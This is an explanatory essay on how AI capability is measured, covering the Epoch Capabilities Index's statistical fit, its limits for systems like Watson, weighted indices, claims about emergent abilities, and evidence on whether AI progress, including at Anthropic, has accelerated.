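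The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, both on the same scale. When C equals D, the model should score 50 per cent, so its odds of success (the share right divided by the share wrong) are 1. Each further point of capability multiplies the odds by the same factor, eᵃ, where a is the benchmark's slope. This gives

score ÷ (1 − score) = e^(a(C − D))

and solving for the score gives

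expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that Watson used to turn its evidence into a confidence score. Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the ARC-AGI puzzles have a slope of 0.21.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
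|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

For a model at 150, a(C − D) on WeirdML is 0.08 × 4.6, or 0.37, and the formula gives a score of 59 per cent. The slope, a, also determines how much of the scale a benchmark covers. Going from 20 to 80 per cent multiplies the odds by 16, from 1/4 to 4, which takes ln(16) ÷ a points, or about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

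A steep benchmark is useful for ranking models close to its difficulty and almost useless for ranking others. By the formula, a model at 170 should score 99.4 per cent on ARC-AGI and a model at 180 should score 99.9 per cent, a difference that one faulty item could hide. On WeirdML, which is less steep, the same two models should score 88 and 94 per cent.

### Comparing models that never took the same test

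The formula lets researchers compare two models that have no test in common, provided that results from other models link the tests they took. Suppose an old model took only an easy test, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. To keep the arithmetic simple, both tests have a slope of 0.1.

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | – |
| Connecting model | 88% | 12% |
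| New model | – | 50% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0, the old model's capability is also 0, because it scored 50 per cent on that test. The connecting model scored 88 per cent on it, so its odds are 0.88 ÷ 0.12, or 7.3, and its capability is ln(7.3) ÷ 0.1, or about 20. It scored only 12 per cent on the hard test, so that test's difficulty must be 20 points above the connecting model's capability, at 40. The new model scored 50 per cent on the hard test, so its capability is also 40. The estimated 40-point gap between the old and new models depends entirely on the connecting model.

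In practice, nobody knows the slopes in advance, and scores contain noise, so the fit needs many connecting models. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, but many of the models share benchmarks. Epoch AI now uses 41 benchmarks. Some scores come from its own tests, which keep the conditions constant, and others come from public leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI expects its own tests and the independent leaderboards, which publish results regardless of outcome, to reduce the effect of selective reporting by developers. It cannot correct for a developer that trained its model to do well on the benchmarks, and it says there is some evidence that developers of open models do this more aggressively.

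Ho and colleagues chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared differences between expected and actual scores. The current ECI uses a Bayesian fit, which finds a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of only the best one. A model's published ECI is the average of its range, with an interval that has a 90 per cent probability of containing the true value if the method's assumptions hold.

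The fit also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If s is the typical error on a benchmark for a model that should score 50 per cent, the typical error at an expected score of m is

2 × s × √(m × (1 − m))

With s at 5 percentage points, the error is 3 points for a model that should score 90 per cent and 1 point for one that should score 99. The fit doesn't use a model's release date, developer or amount of training computation, so any rise in the ECI over time must come from the scores.

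Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10 and 90 per cent, after adjusting the scores to a common range. Scores near 0 or 100 per cent are a poor guide to capability. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a rise from 50 to 51 per cent corresponds to 0.2 points of capability, while a rise from 98 to 99 per cent corresponds to 3.3, so a few marking errors near the ceiling could look like several months of progress. If a model qualifies, Epoch AI uses all its scores, including the extreme ones.

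IRT normally works with single questions, but most developers publish only a total for each benchmark, so Ho and colleagues used the totals. Even with enough data, this means that a benchmark split into two halves of equal difficulty would count twice in the fit, although no model had answered any new questions. The newest benchmarks are also hard to place on the scale because nearly every model still scores close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates their difficulty.

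### From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

The fit first produces raw values on a scale with no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of exactly 130 and GPT-5 has exactly 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (model's raw value − Sonnet's) ÷ (GPT-5's raw value − Sonnet's)

In Ho and colleagues' fit, the raw values were 1.60 for GPT-4, 1.81 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 2.65 for GPT-5. GPT-4 was 0.21 below Sonnet, a quarter of the 0.84 gap between Sonnet and GPT-5, the two models whose scores are fixed. This gives GPT-4 an ECI of 125. Epoch AI later put it at 125.7.

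The table lists some leading models from GPT-4 onwards. The values come from several editions of the index, among them Epoch AI's series of reasoning models and a later Epoch AI table that includes Gemini 3 Pro. The last two rows come from ProPakistani, a technology news site, which reported the ranking in June 2026.

| Model | Date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 | – |
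| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 | 151.5–158.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | Listed June 2026 | 160 | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | Listed June 2026 | 161 | – |

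Claude Fable 5 scores about 35 points higher than GPT-4. The formula gives expected scores of roughly 17 per cent for GPT-4 and 78 per cent for Claude Fable 5 on WeirdML, and 2 and 96 per cent on ARC-AGI. Noise could not plausibly account for a difference that large.

Small differences in score are less reliable. The two fixed models have no interval because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Gemini 3 Pro's interval is almost seven points wide, and Claude Fable 5's one-point lead over GPT-5.5 Pro could easily be chance. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year and that the lead then changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks. Competition has clearly become closer, but in some of those 17 changes the new leader was probably no better than the model it replaced.

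Index values also change when Epoch AI refits the index with new data, even for models that nobody has retested. An earlier edition listed o3 at about 144, with separate entries for its reasoning settings, and the later series gives 147. In the earlier edition, the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 differed by 3.5 points, though their scores were within two percentage points of each other on both mathematics benchmarks in the table.

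A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that their formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a coding benchmark and overestimated several Claude models on GeoBench, a test of recognising places in images. The formula still explained 81 per cent of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. That is a good result for one number per model, and it agrees with the strong general factor in most studies of correlations between tests. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 could have a mathematics ECI of 160, which means it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

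### Why the scale has no place for Watson

Suppose Epoch AI added 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty. GPT-5 would move from 150 to 1,150 and ARC-AGI from 145.4 to 1,145.4. The difference between them would still be 4.6, so the expected score would still be 72 per cent. In general, for any constant k,

a × ((C + k) − (D + k)) = a × (C − D)

The scores do not determine k, so somebody has to choose it. The unit must also be chosen, because halving all the slopes while doubling all the capabilities and difficulties leaves every expected score unchanged. Fixing two models at 130 and 150 sets both k and the unit. Because these choices are arbitrary, ratios of ECI values have no meaning. GPT-5 is not 15 per cent more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as a day at 15°C is not 50 per cent hotter than one at 10°C.

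This freedom is harmless while chains of shared tests connect all the models. Now suppose that there are two groups of systems with no test in common, even indirectly. One group contains Watson and PIQUANT, the older IBM program, with scores on *Jeopardy!* clues. The other contains language models with scores on Epoch AI's benchmarks. Each score depends only on the capability of a system and the difficulty of a test in the same group, so each group has its own constant:

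gap = (C of the language model + k₂) − (C of Watson + k₁)

Changing k₁ moves Watson, PIQUANT and the difficulty of the clues together, so every expected score stays the same but the gap between Watson and the language model changes. A gap of zero, 50 points or minus 1,000 would fit the data equally well. The unit of Watson's group can also be chosen freely, because both fixed models are in the other group. Fitting the combined data would still produce a number, but it would reflect only the program's starting assumptions.

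So Watson has no ECI score, and the 35-point gain from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 cannot be extended back to 2011. Epoch AI has extended the index back only to December 2021, and advises caution with any value from before 2023.

A milder form of the problem affects current models. According to *Epoch AI*, an online profile of the institute, Anthropic uses its own version of the ECI, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Unlike the gap for Watson, the gap between these two sets is defined, but by so few scores that an error in one would shift a whole group of models.

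Language models have since answered *Jeopardy!* clues, which might supply the missing link. Watson got 71.1 per cent right in its blind test. In Looney's test, Llama 3 8B got 62.9 per cent and Llama 3 70B got 89.5 per cent. An earlier edition of the index gave these models ECIs of 116 and 122, so interpolating between them would put Watson at about 118 if the two sets of clues were equally hard.

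If Watson's ECI is 118, it should solve about 74 per cent of the school problems in GSM8K, as Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with the same ECI, does. But IBM never built Watson to solve such problems, and it would almost certainly have scored close to zero. Based on the GSM8K scores of two language models, a system that scores 0.1 per cent should have an ECI of about 59. Watson's ECI would therefore be 118 if estimated from the clues but 59 or lower if estimated from the school problems, a difference larger than the whole rise from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5.

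More quiz questions would make the figure of 118 more precise, but a single capability score still could not describe a system that does well on one kind of task and fails on all the others. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may receive low scores despite being very capable in their own field. Watson would also fail the inclusion rule because it does not have four suitable scores.

### Averages with fixed weights

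A simpler kind of index can include Watson. It is a weighted average of scores on a fixed list of tests, and any task a system cannot attempt counts as zero.

The best-known combined scale is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine tests in four categories, and each category counts for 25 per cent of the score.

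| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Most of these tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase, which asks for business documents based on large collections of files, does not. Judges compare pairs of submissions, and the company combines their choices with the results of pass-or-fail checks into an Elo rating, the kind of rating that chess players have. It then converts the rating into a score between 0 and 1:

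(Elo − 500) ÷ 2,000

GPT-5.5 at its medium setting has a rating of 1,000 by definition, so it scores 0.25 and earns 3.75 of the 15 available points. Another 100 Elo points would add 0.75 points on the index. The company chose the numbers 500 and 2,000 and says it may change them as models improve. The judges are language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Using three judges reduces the risk that one favours its own company's models, but does not remove it.

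AA-Omniscience asks 3,000 factual questions. Accuracy is worth ten points on the index and a low rate of invented answers is worth another five, so a model gains by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Watson's designers also worked on detecting when its answers were likely to be wrong. Only this test and HLE-Diamond consist of short questions that Watson might attempt. Perfect scores on both would give Watson at most 25 out of 100 on the index, and its actual score would be far lower because HLE-Diamond's questions are so hard.

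Watson has a definite place on such an index, but that place depends entirely on the weights, as it did in Dhar and colleagues' measure of generality.

Scores on the index are also hard to compare over time, because Artificial Analysis replaces tests as they saturate, and each change alters what the score measures. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark* reports that version 4.0, released in January 2026, replaced three older tests, including MMLU-Pro, with three harder ones, and that the top score fell from 73 to 50. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed one and changed the weights to favour long tasks that use tools. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings*.

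Artificial Analysis's index is a reasonable way to compare models within one version but a bad way to measure progress across several. Plotting 73, 50 and 65 on one chart would make AI appear to have become worse during 2026, although the models had not changed when the top score fell. If a test worth 10 per cent of the index has a leading score of 95, and the company replaces it with one on which the same model scores 25, the model's index score drops by 7 points. The ECI mostly avoids this because its fit assigns harder tests a higher difficulty, so a low score on one need not reduce a model's estimated capability.

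In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) choose their weights by reference to human abilities. They count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed largely through factor analysis of people's test results. The theory has a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems in the middle, and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom.

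An appendix to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the list with an earlier version of the theory that has 16 broad abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six physical or sensory abilities, such as smell and touch, and define ten domains from the rest, each worth 10 per cent of the total score. GPT-4 scores 27 per cent and GPT-5 scores 57 per cent.

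The ten domain scores are more informative than the totals. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains. GPT-5 scored full marks in two, zero in one, and between 3 and 9 out of 10 in the other seven. The main weakness was storing long-term memories. No domain can contribute more than 10 per cent of the total, so a model cannot make up for a missing ability by becoming superhuman at another. This is an advantage over a plain average of test scores.

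*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares definitions of AGI. It credits this definition with taking its list of abilities from a theory that the definition's supporters cannot revise to suit their conclusions. It objects that the rest of the procedure is open to choice, including the weights, the rule for combining domains, the adaptation of human tests to machines and the conditions for testing memory. The definition also does not state whether performing well when prompted is enough.

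The total depends heavily on the weights. If GPT-5's two best domains counted for 20 per cent each and the other eight for 7.5 per cent each, its total would be 68 per cent. Giving the double weight to its two worst domains instead would lower the total to 47 per cent. The rule for combining domains matters even more. Multiplying the ten scores together, on the theory that a mind needs all ten abilities, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero and show no progress between them.

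A list of abilities borrowed from human psychology may also omit some that a machine lacks, because factor analysis finds the ways in which people differ. Nearly everyone can remember this morning's conversation in the afternoon, so testing that ability may produce few differences between people, yet a language model can lack it. Hendrycks and colleagues do test memory, but other abilities of this kind could still be missing from their list.

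### People on the same scale

An ECI of 150 would be easier to interpret if people were scored on the same scale. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* tried to do this by collecting published human scores and treating groups of people as if they were models. The results are on the raw scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.81 in this fit.

| Group | Capability | Model with a similar value |
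|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | – |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Just below Claude 3 Opus |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Above GPT-5 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Far above GPT-5 |

By this measure, the leading models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. These dates apply only to technical and scientific tests, and they rest on very few human scores, between two and four for most groups. The "top performer" level is based on only two people, a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who scored 90 per cent on hard competition problems and a leading player who scored 90 per cent on GeoBench. One of the two scores for the committee of experts measures how often finance specialists agreed with each other, not how often they were right.

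The lab had to remove 8 of its 38 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI and the common-sense test WinoGrande, to get a sensible ranking. With all 38 included, average humans ranked as more capable than domain experts. The experts had no scores on many of the easy tests, and the average humans had none on the hardest ones. The average humans got most of their marks on common-sense questions and puzzles on which language models used to do very badly, so the fit gave them a high ability estimate.

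Missing scores explain part of this. When the lab assumed that experts would score 100 per cent wherever average people scored above 90, most of the expert groups moved back above the average. But average humans still ranked higher than they should have, and a complete table of scores would probably not solve the problem, because different tasks are difficult for people and for models. A panel of science graduates solved 98 per cent of ARC-AGI's puzzles, while skilled people outside their own field scored 22 per cent on GPQA Diamond, the science exam, so ARC-AGI must be easier than GPQA for these people. It would be harder for a language model that scored 20 per cent on ARC-AGI and 80 per cent on GPQA. A scale that gives each benchmark a single difficulty cannot fit both results.

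The lab therefore fitted a second version in 2026 with four abilities for each person or model. It named them fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (work on long tasks with tools) and legacy question answering. Each benchmark has a weight for every ability:

expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + w₃c₃ + w₄c₄ − d)

Here g is the score from guessing, the c's are the four abilities, the w's are their weights, d is the difficulty and S is the same S-shaped curve as in the ECI. A test-taker can make up for a weak ability with a stronger one that also counts toward the benchmark score.

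The resulting profile is much more believable than a single rank. As of August 2026, the best models were above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed average humans but were still behind experts, and on agentic capabilities they roughly matched skilled generalists. The lab notes that even models from 2023 beat the human groups on the scientific scale, which suggests that that scale's tests depend more on broad recall than on the ability to do research.

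The data are too sparse for much confidence in the details. Only 6 per cent of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the fit produced different sets of abilities. The lab had to assume that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently, and in those runs the best models had not yet passed average humans on fluid intelligence.

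People also appear to be ahead of the models at legacy question answering. But the eight benchmarks that best define this ability have no scores from models released after mid-2024, and most of the models tested on them already scored around 90 per cent.

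## When does a higher score amount to a large gain in general intelligence?

Claude Fable 5 scores about 35 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Whether a gain like this is large depends partly on the type of scale. Some scales only rank systems, others also measure how far apart they are, and a few measure how many times better one system is than another.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

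The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed the usual classification of measurement scales in 1946. A footrace illustrates it. The race starts at 10:00, and Ann finishes at 10:20, Ben at 10:21 and Cara at 10:40.

Ann, Ben and Cara's places in the race (first, second and third) form an ordinal scale, which gives only their order. It doesn't show that Ben finished just behind Ann while Cara was far behind. Their finishing times on the clock (10:20, 10:21 and 10:40) form an interval scale, on which differences are meaningful, so Cara's gap behind Ben is 19 times Ben's gap behind Ann. Ratios of these clock times are not useful, because the clock counts from midnight and not from the start of the race. Their running times (20, 21 and 40 minutes) form a ratio scale, on which zero means no running time, so Cara took twice as long as Ann.

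Saying that one system is "twice as intelligent" as another requires a ratio scale, with a true zero at which a system has no intelligence. IQ has no such zero. Test-makers rank people against others of the same age and convert the ranks into scores with an average of 100, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as one with an IQ of 70. Morris and colleagues' levels of AGI, also based on percentiles, are ordinal, so they rank systems without measuring how far apart they are. The ECI is at best an interval scale, which allows comparisons of the differences between scores but not of their ratios.

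Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, Υ, has a natural zero, the score of an agent that can expect no reward in any environment. An agent with twice the Υ of another can expect twice the weighted reward. But nobody can compute Υ, so we can't use it to say how many times more intelligent a language model is than Watson.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5 on two scales

On the raw scale behind the ECI, Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. They acknowledge that such numbers mean little by themselves, so they looked for a more familiar unit. They compared capability with the time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human needs, that a model completes with a stated probability. Using about 60 per cent of the models that had both figures, they fitted a straight line between capability C and the logarithm of the time horizon, and checked it on the remaining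 models. The result was

task length in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-4, the exponent is 3.69 × 1.60 − 4.58, or 1.32, which gives 3.8 minutes. For GPT-5, it is 5.20, which gives 181 minutes. A 1.05-unit increase in the score therefore corresponds to a 48-fold increase in the time.

OpenAI's o1-mini, which came out between the two, shows how much the choice of scale matters.

| Scale | GPT-4 | o1-mini | GPT-5 | Share of the gain reached by o1-mini |
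|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw capability | 1.60 | 2.16 | 2.65 | 53% |
| ECI, from the same fit | 125 | 138 | 150 | 53% |
| Task length in minutes | 3.8 | 30 | 181 | 15% |

Changing the zero and the unit leaves o1-mini just over halfway along the range, as it should on an interval scale, but converting the scores to minutes moves it close to the start.

Minutes do have a true zero, so GPT-5's tasks are about 48 times as long as GPT-4's, if the conversion is right. That does not mean GPT-5 is 48 times as intelligent. Someone who can run a marathon can run 422 times as far as someone who can run only 100 metres, but few people would call the marathon runner 422 times as fit. The conversion is also rough. Capability explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and because the formula is exponential, an error of 0.1 in C changes the estimated task length by about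 45 per cent.

The even spacing of the capability scale is also partly a convention. Ho and colleagues chose a curve, mainly for its simplicity, that makes equal distances on the scale multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor. Stretching the upper half of the scale and reshaping the curve to match would leave every expected score the same, but o1-mini would no longer be halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

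Even when measured in odds, how many times better one model is than another depends on the benchmark. For the same two models and the same fit, a gain of 25 ECI points multiplies the odds of success by about 7 on WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and by about 190 on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which have a steeper slope.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, as Wei and colleagues claimed in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). If they do, a small rise in a general score could hide a large change in what a model can do. According to *Emergence* (2025), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On tasks given in a prompt with a few examples, scores are no better than guessing until models reach a certain size, then rise well above that level. *Agentic Large Language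 Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding among the abilities that seemed to follow this pattern.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring method could produce the jump. Suppose a model gets credit for a ten-step problem only if every step is right. If mistakes are independent, a model with accuracy p on each step gets credit with probability p¹⁰.

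| Accuracy on each step | Chance of getting all ten steps right | Number of steps at which the chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| 0.65 | 1.3% | 1.6 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 13.5 |

Accuracy on each step rises by 0.15 with each row. The exact-match score barely rises at first, then jumps from 11 to 60 per cent. A researcher who saw only the exact-match scores might think the ability had suddenly appeared in the last model, although it had been improving steadily.

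Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's answers to arithmetic problems by how close they were to the right ones, and the sudden improvement with model size became gradual. They also found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring methods. By choosing a strict enough scoring method, they produced apparent jumps in image-recognition networks, where nobody had reported any.

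Wei replied that strict scoring is often appropriate. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 needs 38, and 37 is no more useful to them than any other wrong answer. This seems correct about usefulness, but it does not show that anything sudden happened inside the model. In the ten-step example, the model's skill grew steadily while it went from nearly useless to fairly useful on problems of that length.

Du and colleagues defended emergence differently. As *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains, they compared models by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rather than by size. They define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. In their experiments, scores on several benchmarks stayed at chance until the loss fell below a certain level, even when the scoring gave partial credit, so Schaeffer and colleagues'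 argument cannot explain the result by itself.

However, loss is not always a reliable guide. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites two models that predicted text equally well but differed dramatically in what they could do when the test material was unlike the training material. The survey also asks whether an ability should count as emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail score but rises smoothly on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* argues that there is no single answer, because whether a jump is real depends on the task and on what counts as mastering it.

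*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes research that attributes the jumps, less dramatically, to two predictable improvements. Larger models are better at using the examples in a prompt, and they benefit more than smaller models from training to follow instructions. A model might then pass many new tests at once because it now understood what they required, without acquiring a separate ability for each.

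The same paper suggests looking for emergence inside the model. A system that finds a compact internal description of a problem may be able to handle new cases, while one with a long list of special rules could get the same score on familiar cases without gaining that ability. Looking for such a description is a better test than the shape of a graph, but it requires knowing how a model produces its answers, which researchers know for only a few simple tasks.

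Partial credit can make a large gain look small. When a model's accuracy per step rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing correctly rises from about 13 to 69. A fair account of a gain includes both the accuracy per step and the success rate on whole tasks.

### Three ways to judge the size of a gain

The most developed yardstick is the number of years that earlier progress would have taken to produce the same gain. It needs only an interval scale, so a missing zero does no harm. The research group AI Impacts used it in *Discontinuous progress in history*, a 2020 study that looked for sudden advances in 37 technological trends:

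size in years = (new value − value expected from the old trend) ÷ old yearly rate

Suppose an index has been rising by 10 points a year, and a new model scores 40 points above the trend. This is a discontinuity of four years, because the index would have taken four years to rise that much at its earlier rate. AI Impacts found ten events in the history of technology that caused discontinuities of clearly more than a hundred years. Measured by energy released per kilogram of explosive, the first nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of the earlier trend. In computer chess, the group found no discontinuity of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

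Language models have not yet made a jump of that size on a general index. Ho and colleagues estimate that the leading models gained 0.55 raw units a year. At that rate, a jump equal to ten years of progress would be 5.5 units in a single release, or about five times the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The size of a gain doesn't depend on its speed, so two steps the size of GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be the same gain whether they took four years or four months.

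This yardstick can't measure the gain since Watson, because there is no earlier trend that contains both Watson and language models.

A second measure is how much of the range of human ability a system has crossed, and how quickly. AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from human beginner level to better than any human, and that Go programs took at least 30. Language models seem to be crossing the range much faster, judging by General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's attempt to place people on the raw capability scale. It put a domain expert 1.00 units above a skilled generalist, which is about the same as the one-generation gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 in Ho and colleagues' separate fit (1.05 units).

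That would be a large gain by most people's standards. But the Lab's figures rest on very few human scores, mostly from technical tests. The range of human ability also varies by task. Almost all adults can recognise a cup, so a small improvement could move a machine from below nearly everyone to above nearly everyone. In chess, the gap between a beginner and a champion is very large.

The remaining yardstick, breadth, is the number of new kinds of task that a system can do. It comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "general", and a count has a true zero. Its weakness is that the result depends on what counts as one kind. On a hypothetical list of 100 kinds of task, one of which is answering quiz questions, Watson might pass only that one and a language model might pass 60, including the quiz, which would make the model 60 times as broad. If someone then divides the quiz into 20 subjects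 and counts each separately, Watson passes 20 kinds and the model passes 79, so the ratio falls to about 4.

The difference is 59 under both ways of counting, because the change affects only tasks that both systems can do. Listing the tasks that one system can do and the other can't is therefore more informative than any ratio. Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains of human ability allow a crude version of this list. GPT-5 had some ability in most of the domains where GPT-4 had none, and this is true however the domains are weighted.

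### Has progress accelerated?

On an interval scale, it is meaningful to say that AI is improving "twice as fast" as before, because this compares two differences, but not that a model is "twice as intelligent". Whether progress has sped up still depends on the scale used. If capability rises by a steady 0.55 units a year, task length grows about 7.6-fold each year under Ho and colleagues' formula. A task length of 3 hours would then reach 23 hours after one year and 174 after two. The yearly gain in task length rises from 20 hours to 151, although the gain on the capability scale is the same in both years.

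Ho and colleagues looked for a change of speed by fitting two straight lines that could meet at any date. The best fit put the break in April 2024, when the yearly gain rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units. This 1.95-fold acceleration is just under the twofold threshold they had set. It agrees with a change in METR's time horizons, whose doubling time seems to have shortened from seven months to four in 2024. However, the two measures are closely correlated, so their agreement is weaker evidence of an acceleration than it would be if they were independent.

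The method raises many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues ran it on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected one 38 per cent of the time on average, with rates from 14 to 54 per cent depending on the noise and the period. So even if the method caught every real acceleration, a detection should multiply the odds that one had happened by only about 2.6 (1 ÷ 0.38). Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to decide what to investigate.

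Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives stronger evidence. It fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and judged each by how well it predicted later models' results from earlier ones. On three measures (the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests), a straight line did badly. The best fit was one line for models that don't write out their reasoning and another, two to three times as steep, for models that do, with a single jump between them. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data aren't enough to predict how fast progress will be next.

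The fourth measure, based on a newer version of WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each of its tasks and no outside tools. Developers have concentrated on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and the three measures that accelerated mostly test those fields. Epoch AI cautions that WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before the reasoning models, which makes an acceleration hard to detect. Still, the simplest reading is that progress sped up most where answers are easy to check, which is narrower than a speed-up in general intelligence.

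A combined trend can also accelerate when none of its parts does. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives the example of leading AI companies' revenue, which grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, and Anthropic's was becoming a larger share of the total. Total growth would therefore have sped up even if each company's growth rate had stayed constant. An index of the best models can likewise accelerate when a company that improves faster takes the lead.

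#### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff of the evaluation group spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

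The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying this means Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it. By AI Impacts' measure, this puts the company about one year ahead of its old trend, a tenth of the smallest jump the group looked for in chess.

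This result depends heavily on unreleased models. Including them makes it hard to argue that there was a single jump, at the model called Mythos, with ordinary progress before and after it. Someone who looked only at public models could argue this, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi. The internal models are also why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5.

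Other choices in the analysis lower the estimate. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. METR says this may be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

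Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two further reservations. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If normal progress were 30 per cent faster than in those years, a 1.9-fold acceleration would shrink to about 1.5-fold.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that about 80 per cent of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these quick polls as very weak evidence. Even an accurate figure would measure only individual productivity, which can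 rise twelvefold while the company's progress merely doubles, because experiments and decisions still take time.

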